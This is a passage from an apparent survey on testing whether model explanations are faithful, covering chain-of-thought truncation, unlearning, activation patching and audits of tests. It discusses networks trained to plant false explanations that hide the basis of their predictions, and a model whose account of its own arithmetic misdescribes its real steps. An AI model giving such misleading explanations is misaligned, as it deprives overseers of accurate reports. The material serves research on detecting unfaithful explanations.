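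The models must still have learned something from the training about which words matter, because no fixed habit of mentioning or omitting insertions could have earned these scores. It may be general knowledge, for example that "secretly" tends to change a judgement about motives. Cheah and colleagues could check this by training a different model to predict the same influences from the text alone. If it did equally well, the original model's success would not require access to its own computation. A prediction test of the trained models would also help, because the reward never involved a reader.

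Such a test might not favour the trained models. They wrote shorter explanations, especially when they judged that the insertion had no effect, which reduces the risk of mentioning the insertion by mistake. Cheah and colleagues warn that this could remove context that a human overseer needs. Mayne and colleagues suggest using the NSG as a training reward, which would discourage uninformative explanations. But the explaining model and the predictor would then be much like a jointly trained extractor and classifier. The explanations could develop signals that help the predictor but mean something else to a person.

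## Interventions on the model's internal states

Suppose a network receives three positive whole numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and answers "yes" when $a + b$ is greater than $c$. Its explanation is that it adds $a$ and $b$, then compares the sum with $c$. A "sum-first" network works this way. A "difference-first" network subtracts $b$ from $c$ and compares the result with $a$. Both networks give the same answer for every input, so a test that only changes the input can't show which of them the explanation describes. The explanation is also equally useful for predicting either network's answers.

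Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanism. They measure this match by comparing the intermediate values the explanation gives for each layer with the numbers that layer actually computes, called its activations. For the input $(2, 3, 9)$, the explanation implies an intermediate value of 5, which the sum-first network contains. The difference-first network contains a 6 instead.

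To test the steps of an explanation, an evaluator therefore has to intervene between the input and the output. The steps a model writes down are the easiest to access.

### Cutting short or corrupting a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiments on written reasoning steps, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked the model for an answer at that point and checked whether it matched the original answer. If the model already gives the same answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not produce it.

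They also had another language model rewrite one sentence of a chain to include a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the continuation arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Its answer changed with the chain, even though the question still contained the right figure.

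The table gives results for six of the tasks. The scores in the first two columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
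| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for school science. This dependence also had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

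Two further experiments tested whether the model used the chain in hidden ways. Replacing the chain with a row of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra computing time. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code in the phrasing. But a paraphrase keeps the chain's facts, so this test could not detect a code in the choice of facts, which would be the closest equivalent of label encoding in a selection model.

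Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's on seven of the eight tasks, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without writing out any reasoning. The study predates reasoning models and their much longer chains, so its figures are a poor guide to current systems, but later work still uses its procedures.

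These procedures measure causal faithfulness, which is how much the answer depends on the text. A changed answer proves that the model used the text, though perhaps in a way that a reader wouldn't guess. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have worked out the answer internally by the same steps before writing them down, in which case the chain is accurate but unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and say they had no independent way to find out the model's real reasoning.

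### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought leaves the knowledge behind it in the network's weights. If "copper conducts electricity" is deleted from a chain about circuits, for example, the network can still use that fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore leave the text unchanged and try to erase the knowledge from the weights.

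They split each chain into sentences and start from a fresh copy of the model for each one. Five rounds of training make the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable, while a penalty keeps the model's behaviour on other sentences close to the original. The training alters only one set of matrices in each layer, which earlier research had identified as a store of facts. The altered copy then answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning, so that no text can restore what it has lost. The chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer:

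$$\mathrm{FF} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y^{(i)} \neq y \text{ for some step } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(i)}$ is the answer after the model has unlearned step $i$. The test applies only to questions on which the original model gives the same answer with and without a chain.

Unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by an average of 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset. Such training could also damage the model, so Tutek and colleagues checked for side effects. At least 94.8% of the answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and accuracy on a general exam fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

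The experiments covered four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of questions, while adding a mistake to the written chain changed it for 16% to 65%. Unlearning had the higher rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that tests on the text alone can miss reasoning the model relied on.

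Some of these changes will be accidental. If unlearning one step alters about 3% of unrelated answers, and a chain has about five steps, then side effects alone would change the answer for roughly 14% of chains, assuming the steps are independent. That is well below most reported rates but not far below the lowest.

Steps that state the conclusion are a bigger problem. In one example that Tutek and colleagues analyse, the last step names the model's answer, and unlearning that step makes the answer less probable. Making a model unlearn "so the answer is copper" would probably make copper less probable however the model had arrived at it. The result would be more convincing if the test counted only steps that leave the answer out.

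Tutek and colleagues offer further evidence that unlearning affects more than the model's final answer. In 67% to 94% of the cases examined, another language model judged that the altered model's new chain supported a different answer. But a model that invents reasons to fit its answer would also write a chain supporting its new answer. Tutek and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly the unlearning worked and how often the answer changed, and take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. They acknowledge that stronger unlearning also does more damage to the model, so the correlation is weak support for that conclusion.

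If unlearning a step doesn't change the answer, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have reached the same answer another way, or the chain may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. They also asked people how strongly each step supported the answer, and the ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step. This is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human judgement can't replace a test of faithfulness.

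The method can produce a different result from the hint experiments. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies it to chains of thought that a hint test had classed as unfaithful, and argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Atanasova and colleagues had already conceded that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the inserted words.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether tests on the text and tests on the weights measure the same property. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model toward the chains that scored well. Then they measured whether the model's scores on the other tests had improved. The table counts the settings in which those scores improved.

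| Training target | Scores measured afterwards | Settings with an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the text | Unlearning test | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning test | Tests on the text | 47 of 55 |
| One test that alters the text | Other tests that alter the text | 96 of 144 |

Tests that alter the text agreed with each other less than they agreed with the unlearning test, perhaps partly because a good score requires opposite reactions. A model should change its answer when its chain contains a mistake and keep it when someone only rewords the chain, so a model that becomes more sensitive to its text in general will improve on the first test and may get worse on the second. The counts include improvements of any size, and the gains on the unlearning test were small, averaging at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 after training on a text test.

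### Replacing one internal value with another

Unlike unlearning, which changes a network permanently and rather bluntly, activation patching changes a single internal value during a single prediction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the sentences "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". An evaluator runs the model on the Rome sentence and saves the activations at one word in one layer. She then runs it on the Paris sentence, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the output changes from France to Italy, those activations carry the information about which city the sentence names.

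Patching can also separate the sum-first network from the difference-first one. Take the inputs $(2, 3, 9)$ and $(6, 4, 20)$. The correct answer to both is "no", since 5 is less than 9 and 10 is less than 20. If some internal value holds $a + b$, as the explanation claims, then replacing the 5 from the first input with the 10 from the second should change the output to "yes", because 10 is greater than 9. The sum-first network does output "yes". In the difference-first network, the value that an evaluator might mistake for the sum is $c - b$. Patching replaces 6 with 16, the network compares 2 with 16, and the output stays "no", so the explanation fails for this network.

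Because the predicted answer differs from the correct answer to either input, a network couldn't pass the test by copying the second input's answer along with the patched value.

Causal abstraction extends this check to a whole algorithm. The evaluator states which activations correspond to which variable of the algorithm, swaps each variable between many pairs of inputs, and makes the same swap in the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed scoring the result by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

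$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathbb{1}\big[f\big(x;\ h(x) \leftarrow h(x')\big) = A\big(x;\ v(x) \leftarrow v(x')\big)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm in the explanation, $h$ is the group of activations that supposedly holds the variable $v$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. A score of 1 for every variable means every swap had the effect the explanation predicts.

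Finding the sum in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. The difference-first network might also contain a neuron that computes $a + b$ but connects to nothing. For the input $(2, 3, 9)$, that neuron would output 5, which would appear to support the explanation, but patching it would not change the prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and patching in activations from another input must be able to make the model mistake one case for another.

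### A model that misdescribed its own addition

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a real case much like the difference-first network. Their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens to get 9. But the computation they traced ran along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together the two results gave 95.

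The schoolbook method gives the same answer as the model on every sum the model gets right, so the model's explanation matches its behaviour on those sums but misdescribes the steps. This is probably because the model learned to describe addition from texts written by people, but learned to do addition separately, by whatever means reduced its errors. The tracing is limited because it relies on a substitute network, built from more readable components, that only approximates the original. Even so, a model that carried the 1 would not need a separate estimate of the sum's size.

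### Training models to report on their activations

Training might teach models to describe their internal steps accurately if they don't do so by default. Li and colleagues trained language models, which they call explainers, to answer questions about a fixed target model, Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and has to state which inputs activate it. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate the direction, a good answer would be "city names".

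Another task uses patching. The explainer receives a sentence, the position of a patch and the activations to insert, and has to predict whether the target's output will change and, if so, what it will become. Anyone can then carry out the patch and check whether the prediction was right.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it. The table gives their results for describing directions. The first score is another language model's rating of how well a description matches a reference label. The second is the correlation, on ordinary text, between the real activations and those a simulator predicts from the description. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

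| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with labels | Correlation with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations converted without preparation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations converted with preparation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target model did better than a model almost nine times its size, and Li and colleagues also report an advantage for self-explanation in the patching task. They conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. The table suggests a more modest conclusion, because Llama 3 8B, a different but closely related model, did as well as the target. Performance seems to depend on how similar the explaining model's activations are to the target's. The larger model also did worse partly because its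 activations differ in size from the target's and need converting. Preparing the conversion beforehand raised its scores considerably.

The scores in the table are also weaker evidence than a patching result. The reference labels describe the inputs on which a direction is active, and a direction can be active without influencing the output. The explainer also describes activations that a researcher has chosen and given it. It does not identify which of its own activations led it to an answer, and its training leaves it slightly different from the target it describes. A self-explaining model of the kind discussed so far would have to select the relevant activations itself.

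### When incompatible explanations pass the same test

Even a perfect patching result may not identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

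They tried both strategies that researchers use. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's answers, and then interpret its neurons. Many circuits reproduced the answers without error, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations in terms of logic gates. The second is to start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that match its variables. They tried only two algorithms, and both achieved perfect IIA, each in more than one part of the network. The explanations were incompatible in that they described different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

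A third network for comparing $a + b$ with $c$ shows more clearly how this can happen. This "one-step" network copies all three numbers into its first layer, then computes $a + b - c$ in a single operation and answers "yes" if the result is positive. No neuron holds $a + b$, but researchers often allow a variable to be spread over several neurons, so an evaluator can still replace the sum by shifting $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. With the same two inputs as before, raising the sum from 5 to 10 turns 2 and 3 into 4.5 and 5.5. The network then computes $4.5 + 5.5 - 9 = 1$ and answers "yes", as the sum-first explanation predicts.

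The evaluator can also swap $c - b$. Raising it from 6 to 16 turns $b$ into −2 and $c$ into 14, so the network computes $2 - 2 - 14 = -14$ and answers "no", as the difference-first explanation predicts. Both explanations pass for every pair of inputs, even though the network neither adds first nor subtracts first.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this is a defect. If an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour and let people control it, several may be acceptable. That standard seems right for an engineer who wants to know what will happen if the sum changes. It is less satisfactory when an explanation is meant to report the steps the model took, since both explanations of the one-step network are false about the order.

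They also consider stricter criteria. One is to reject swaps that create unfamiliar activations, such as 4.5 in a layer that only holds whole numbers. This wouldn't help here, because both explanations also predict the results of swaps that produce positive whole numbers. Requiring each variable to have its own neuron would exclude both, but it would also exclude true explanations of networks that spread their variables over many neurons. They also discuss validating an explanation by several complementary criteria, which should rule out some explanations but may leave more than one.

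Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend uniqueness with an argument from the philosophy of science. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as representations under intervention, it would be a miracle for the explanation to be far from the truth. They conclude that a network has one ideal explanation and that successful explanations approximate it. But both explanations of the one-step network succeed without a miracle, because $(a + b) - c$ and $a - (c - b)$ are the same quantity. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness is more useful here than the argument, because it requires an explanation's stages to match the model's layers, and the one-step network has no separate stage for adding or subtracting.

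*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests a less demanding goal. Researchers can ask whether different methods find equivalent features without assuming a single true account. They can define equivalence using the theory of identifiability, which studies when data determine a model's parameters. Two explanations that differ only in the order in which they add terms might then count as one.

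In other cases, more varied inputs can show which interpretation is correct. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the Spanish translation masculine. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct. Sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish the two, but a sentence about a female doctor could. They argue that an interpretation should hold on such unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on it. They add that many features found by current methods don't have consistent effects even across similar inputs.

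## How the tests themselves are checked and chosen

When a test rejects an explanation, either the explanation or the test could be at fault. Researchers can hardly tell which with an ordinary network, because nobody has independent knowledge of what the network relied on. They can get that knowledge by training a network to give false explanations or editing one so that it reasons in a known way. They then run the test and see whether its result is correct.

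Few tests have had to pass such a check. According to Azzolin and colleagues, researchers have usually validated tests for graph networks by comparing the scores with explanations that people consider correct, or by making explanations increasingly random and checking that the scores worsen. A test can do well on both and still accept a planted false explanation.

### Auditing networks with planted explanations

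To check the tests, Azzolin and colleagues reused the networks they had trained to hide the basis of their predictions, such as those that highlight a green or violet node while counting red and blue ones. An auditor receives graphs with the network's explanations, can run the network on altered copies of each graph, and must decide which explanations to reject. Nearly all the explanations are false, so a good test should reject nearly all of them.

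Most tests produce a score on a scale of their own, which makes it hard to say where rejection should begin. The benchmark therefore counts changed predictions. For a set $D$ of graphs $G$ with explanations $R$, the rejection ratio is

$$\mathrm{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\ \max_{G'\in\mathcal{I}}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(G')\neq f(G)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ contains the altered graphs that the test allows, up to 50 for each original. The whole model $f$ runs again on every altered graph, so the extractor also chooses again. For a test that alters the graph outside the explanation, a single changed prediction in 50 tries is enough for rejection. For a test that alters the explanation itself, an unchanged prediction leads to rejection. A prediction also counts as changed if it becomes very uncertain, for example if the probability lands between 0.4 and 0.6 in a task with two classes.

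These rules make the ratio a best case for each test. In ordinary use, most tests average over many alterations, so a rare change of prediction would hardly affect the average. A ratio of 100% doesn't prove that a test is good, because a test that rejected every explanation would also reach it.

No existing test did well on every dataset. Replacing everything outside the explanation with the non-explanation part of another graph caught about 99% of the planted explanations on the digits and the molecules, but at most 3% on the coloured graphs. Removing random edges outside the explanation also scored around zero on the coloured graphs. The test that keeps only the explanation failed on the short texts, and the test that removes the explanation caught 4–5% on the molecules.

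The coloured graphs show how a test can miss so much. Suppose the extractor follows the rule described earlier, selecting the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node otherwise. The table gives each test's result on two graphs. The explanation is the violet node for the graph with more blue nodes and the green node for the other.

| Change to the graph | Five blue, three red | Three blue, five red |
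|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | reject | accept |
| Remove the explanation | accept | accept |
| Remove random edges from the rest | accept | accept |
| Replace the rest with that of another graph | accept | accept |
| Remove random nodes and edges from the rest | reject | reject |

Removing edges can't expose this code because it doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. Replacing the rest of the graph also fails, because in this benchmark the replacement always comes from a graph of the same class. A graph with more blue nodes receives the rest of another graph with more blue nodes, so the answer stays the same.

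If only the violet node remains, blue is no longer ahead and the answer changes, which exposes the code. If only the green node remains, red and blue are tied at zero. The extractor selects the green node in a tie, so the answer is still "no" and the explanation passes the test.

Removing the explanation takes away the signal that the classifier needs, so the answer changes and the violet node counts as necessary, even though it is necessary only as a code for the answer. Azzolin and colleagues argue that tests of this kind are unsuitable for detecting label encoding, because the classifier always depends on the code. Also requiring the explanation to pass the test that keeps only the explanation wouldn't help, since the green node passes both. For the molecules, the planted explanation for one class consists of carbon atoms, and a molecule without them has lost so much that a changed prediction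 proves little.

Only the last alteration in the table works for both graphs, because it can reverse the majority while leaving the explanation in place.

### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues turned this alteration into a test of their own, the extension sufficiency test (EST), which they also used to find false explanations in ordinarily trained networks. It measures

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big),$$

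where $d$ is the distance between two predictions. The maximum runs over every graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original. If removing something outside the explanation can change the prediction, one of these graphs will reveal it.

Checking all of them is rarely possible. The graph with five blue and three red nodes has nine nodes besides the violet one, which allows 512 combinations even before any edges are removed. A graph with 100 red and blue nodes allows more than $10^{30}$. EST therefore tries a random sample, again 50 in the benchmark. Each time, it keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for the remaining edges.

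EST caught 94–100% of the planted explanations on the digits and the molecules, and 48–62% on the coloured graphs and the short texts. It was the only test whose detection ratio never came close to zero. EST needs 50 extra predictions per explanation, whereas the test that keeps only the explanation needs one. For GSAT on the coloured graphs, EST's ratio rose to about 65% with more tries, while the other tests levelled off at about 17% or did not improve.

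Sampling can explain many of the misses. Suppose a network follows the violet-and-green rule exactly and a graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones. After half the nodes are removed at random, blue nodes no longer outnumber red ones in about 2.8% of tries, so 50 tries would expose the code about 76% of the time. With 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, 50 tries would almost never expose it. Keeping only the violet node would expose the code in both graphs with a single prediction, so it makes sense to run that test as well.

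The example also shows why EST takes the largest change in prediction instead of the average. For the graph with 60 blue nodes, the average change would be about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an entirely false explanation would appear to score very well.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that if EST could check every possible graph, it would accept an explanation that guarantees the prediction. It would reject a trivial explanation, such as a single blue node from a network whose prediction actually depends on counting. The proof does not cover EST when it checks only a sample of 50.

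### Accepting true explanations as well

A useful test also has to accept good explanations. To check this, Azzolin and colleagues trained the networks to highlight everything the task requires. On the coloured graphs, this meant all the blue nodes for "yes" and all the red nodes for "no"; on the digits, it meant the digit and its immediate surroundings. A good test should reject almost none of these. The table gives the range of rejection ratios across the three kinds of network.

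| Change | Coloured graphs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 1% | 1–22% |
| Replace the rest with that of another graph | 76–93% | 35–86% |
| Alter the relevance scores | 13–57% | 7–93% |
| Remove random edges from the rest | 0–1% | 1–15% |
| EST | 1% | 1–7% |

Replacing the rest of the graph catches nearly all false explanations, but the test looks much less useful once its rejections of sufficient ones are counted. Suppose half of a network's explanations on the digits are false and half are sufficient. If the test rejects 99% of the false ones and 86% of the sufficient ones, a rejection is right only about 54% of the time. With EST's least favourable figures, 94% and 7%, a rejection is right about 93% of the time.

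Whether the rejections on the coloured graphs are mistakes depends on what the explanation means. Five blue nodes guarantee the answer "yes" in a graph with three red ones. If the test replaces the rest of that graph with the rest of a larger one, it might add 40 red nodes, which would change the answer to "no". Azzolin and colleagues count this as a wrong rejection. They are right if the explanation means only that nothing else in this graph could have changed the answer, but the rejection is correct if it means that five blue nodes are enough in any graph.

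EST still misses many unfaithful explanations in harder cases. In the experiment with coloured corners, the networks' explanations showed only the digit, but their predictions also relied on the corner colours. EST rejected about 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's, little better than the test that keeps only the explanation, which rejected 51% and 45%. The test that removes edges rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and about 16% of GSAT's.

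The tests that need less computation were also erratic on networks trained without an attack. On the coloured graphs, the test that keeps only the explanation rejected an average of 54% of SMGNN's explanations, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points between runs. In one run, SMGNN marked green and violet nodes for graphs whose answer was "no". EST rejected 99% of these explanations and edge removal rejected 98%, but the test that keeps only the explanation rejected none. Edge removal probably worked here because a trained network, unlike the simple rule, can respond to edges irrelevant to the task.

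Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that EST can reject a true explanation because the altered graphs are unusual, a problem it shares with other removal tests. They accept this risk because they think misleading a user is worse. They also acknowledge that EST can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation. For example, it accepted the whole texts that GSAT returned. Its result therefore means little unless the size of the explanation is also known.

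### Language models with known reasoning

For written explanations, the equivalent is a language model whose reasons a researcher has set. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made such models by editing what a model had stored about a particular subject. They used the edited models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and checked which of the two each test rated as more faithful.

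The measure is diagnosticity, which Chun Sik Chan and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for tests of weights and highlighted words. If $u$ is the faithful explanation, $v$ the unfaithful one and $F$ the test's score, then

$$\text{diagnosticity} = P\big(F(u) > F(v)\big).$$

A test that scored explanations at random, without ties, would prefer the faithful one half the time.

One of the paper's examples is the question "Is Rihanna a researcher?" If a model answers "no" because it has stored that she is a singer, a faithful explanation should give that reason. If an edit then makes the model treat her as a painter, the answer is still "no", but the faithful explanation is now "she is a painter". A test that only rewarded sensible explanations would still score "she is a singer" higher, because only that explanation is true of the real Rihanna.

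Zaman and Srivastava compared tests on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that require several facts. The results varied by task and model, but the best test overall was Filler Tokens, which replaces a chain of thought with meaningless text to see whether the answer depends on the chain. Lanham and colleagues, for example, used a row of dots. This test doesn't examine what the explanation claims. Its success may mean that the models' answers depended more on text that agreed with what the edit had stored.

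Tests that return a continuous score generally did better than yes-or-no tests, though continuous scores could be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model. Their advantage is partly to be expected, because a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same result and so can't rank them. Siegel and colleagues measured changes in probability instead of changes of answer for a similar reason.

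The method depends on how well the edit works. If the edited model still uses the old fact in some contexts, the explanation labelled faithful may be false, and a good test would get a lower score for correctly rejecting it. Preferring one explanation over another also doesn't determine the threshold for accepting a single explanation, which the auditor of a graph network has to set.

### Why sound measures can disagree

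Even measures that work as intended can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features, here called A, B, C and D. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature alone lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D.

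The table compares three explanations, each a set of weights. Infidelity removes one feature at a time in this example. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the largest weights as the rationale.

| Weights for A, B, C, D | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
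| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure gives the best score to a different explanation, with good reason. The weights 12, 3, 2 and 1 equal the effects of removing each feature individually. But A and B alone produce a score of only 1, while B and C produce 7, the highest of the three pairs. Removing just C or just D has little effect because either one can largely make up for the loss of the other, but removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1.

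The reversals occur even in this model, where adding a feature never lowers the score, and they don't come from sampling error. The example proves that such conflicts are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are in trained networks.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to three choices that every such measure makes. They write a measure of how faithful an explanation $e$ is for an input $x$ as

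$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with $x$, $\ell$ determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. Eight published measures can be rewritten in this form without changing how they rank explanations.

EST can catch the violet node and removing edges can't because the two tests make different comparisons. AOPC and PGI both alter the features an explanation ranks highest, but they differ in what counts as agreement. An explanation does better under AOPC when the predicted class's score falls, and under PGI when that score changes in either direction. A rise in probability from 0.70 to 0.85 therefore counts against the explanation under AOPC and in its favour under PGI. The graph with 60 blue nodes gets either a nearly perfect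 average or a rejection, depending on how a test combines its results.

A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but highlighting a phrase could mean either that the prediction depends on the phrase or that the phrase is enough to produce the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to decide which meaning matters, and should base that decision on how people will use the explanation.

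Shanklin and colleagues do not think the eight measures express rival ideas of faithfulness, because all eight judge an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs. The measures agree on this partly because their framework admits only measures of this type. No setting of the three choices would satisfy someone who wants an explanation to match the model's internal steps, because no altered input can distinguish a network that adds first from one that subtracts first. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this would be a dispute about the concept itself, and they limit their conclusion to weights and rationales.

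### Telling people why a lender refused them credit

Their case study is a notice that lenders in the United States must send when they refuse someone credit. The lender must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and under the official guidance these must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, since a lender that has to explain its decisions is less free to base them on a protected characteristic. They are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short and improve their applications or correct errors.

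Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a faithfulness measure that replaces groups of the applicant's factors with those of the approved profile. A notice scores higher if the predicted risk falls further when the replaced group contains more of the factors the notice names.

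One choice is which approved profile to compare an applicant with. Suppose an applicant uses 60% of her available credit and has missed two payments. Applicants who barely qualify use 55% and the strongest use 5%, and neither group has missed any payments. Her credit use may look like the main problem when she is compared with the strongest applicants, but the missed payments are clearly the main problem when she is compared with those who barely qualify.

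The bank's researchers allow several profiles but illustrate the procedure with a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The guidance gives their view limited support, since one example uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score but another uses the average of all applicants.

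Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

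Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but cause another. Suppose both factors are bad, and either one is enough to trigger the penalty of 4. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both effects are 0 and neither factor would appear in the notice. The law's purposes therefore rule out some measures in this case but don't determine which one to use, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open.

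### Choosing a test or distrusting them all

Others have drawn a harsher conclusion from such conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite an earlier paper in which Azzolin, Longa and others doubted whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for some graph networks.

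Disagreement between measures is weak evidence for this conclusion on its own. In the example with four features, each of the three measures is correct for a different question, so an evaluator who knows which question matters can ignore the other two measures. The planted explanations are a much stronger reason to distrust the tests, because several widely used tests give the wrong result when an auditor checks whether an explanation hides something the network relied on.

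A measure must therefore be reliable as well as suited to its use. Shanklin and colleagues accept that reliability is a separate question, but argue that deciding what to measure comes first. Once a lender has decided what to measure, it could check its test in the same way as the auditor of a graph network. It could build a scoring model that refuses some applicants for a known reason, and see whether the test rejects notices that omit that reason.

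A lender that can choose the measure could pick one that its notices already pass. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the three choices and the reasons for them, which would at least let a regulator dispute the choice of approved profile as well as the score.

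## A language model built to meet stated conditions

Steerling-8B is a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to general text, and Guide Labs calls it inherently interpretable. Designers rarely define that term exactly, but Guide Labs listed five conditions for it in its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, so the model can be judged by its designers' own standard. Guide Labs changed the training data, architecture and training objective to meet these conditions.

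### The five conditions

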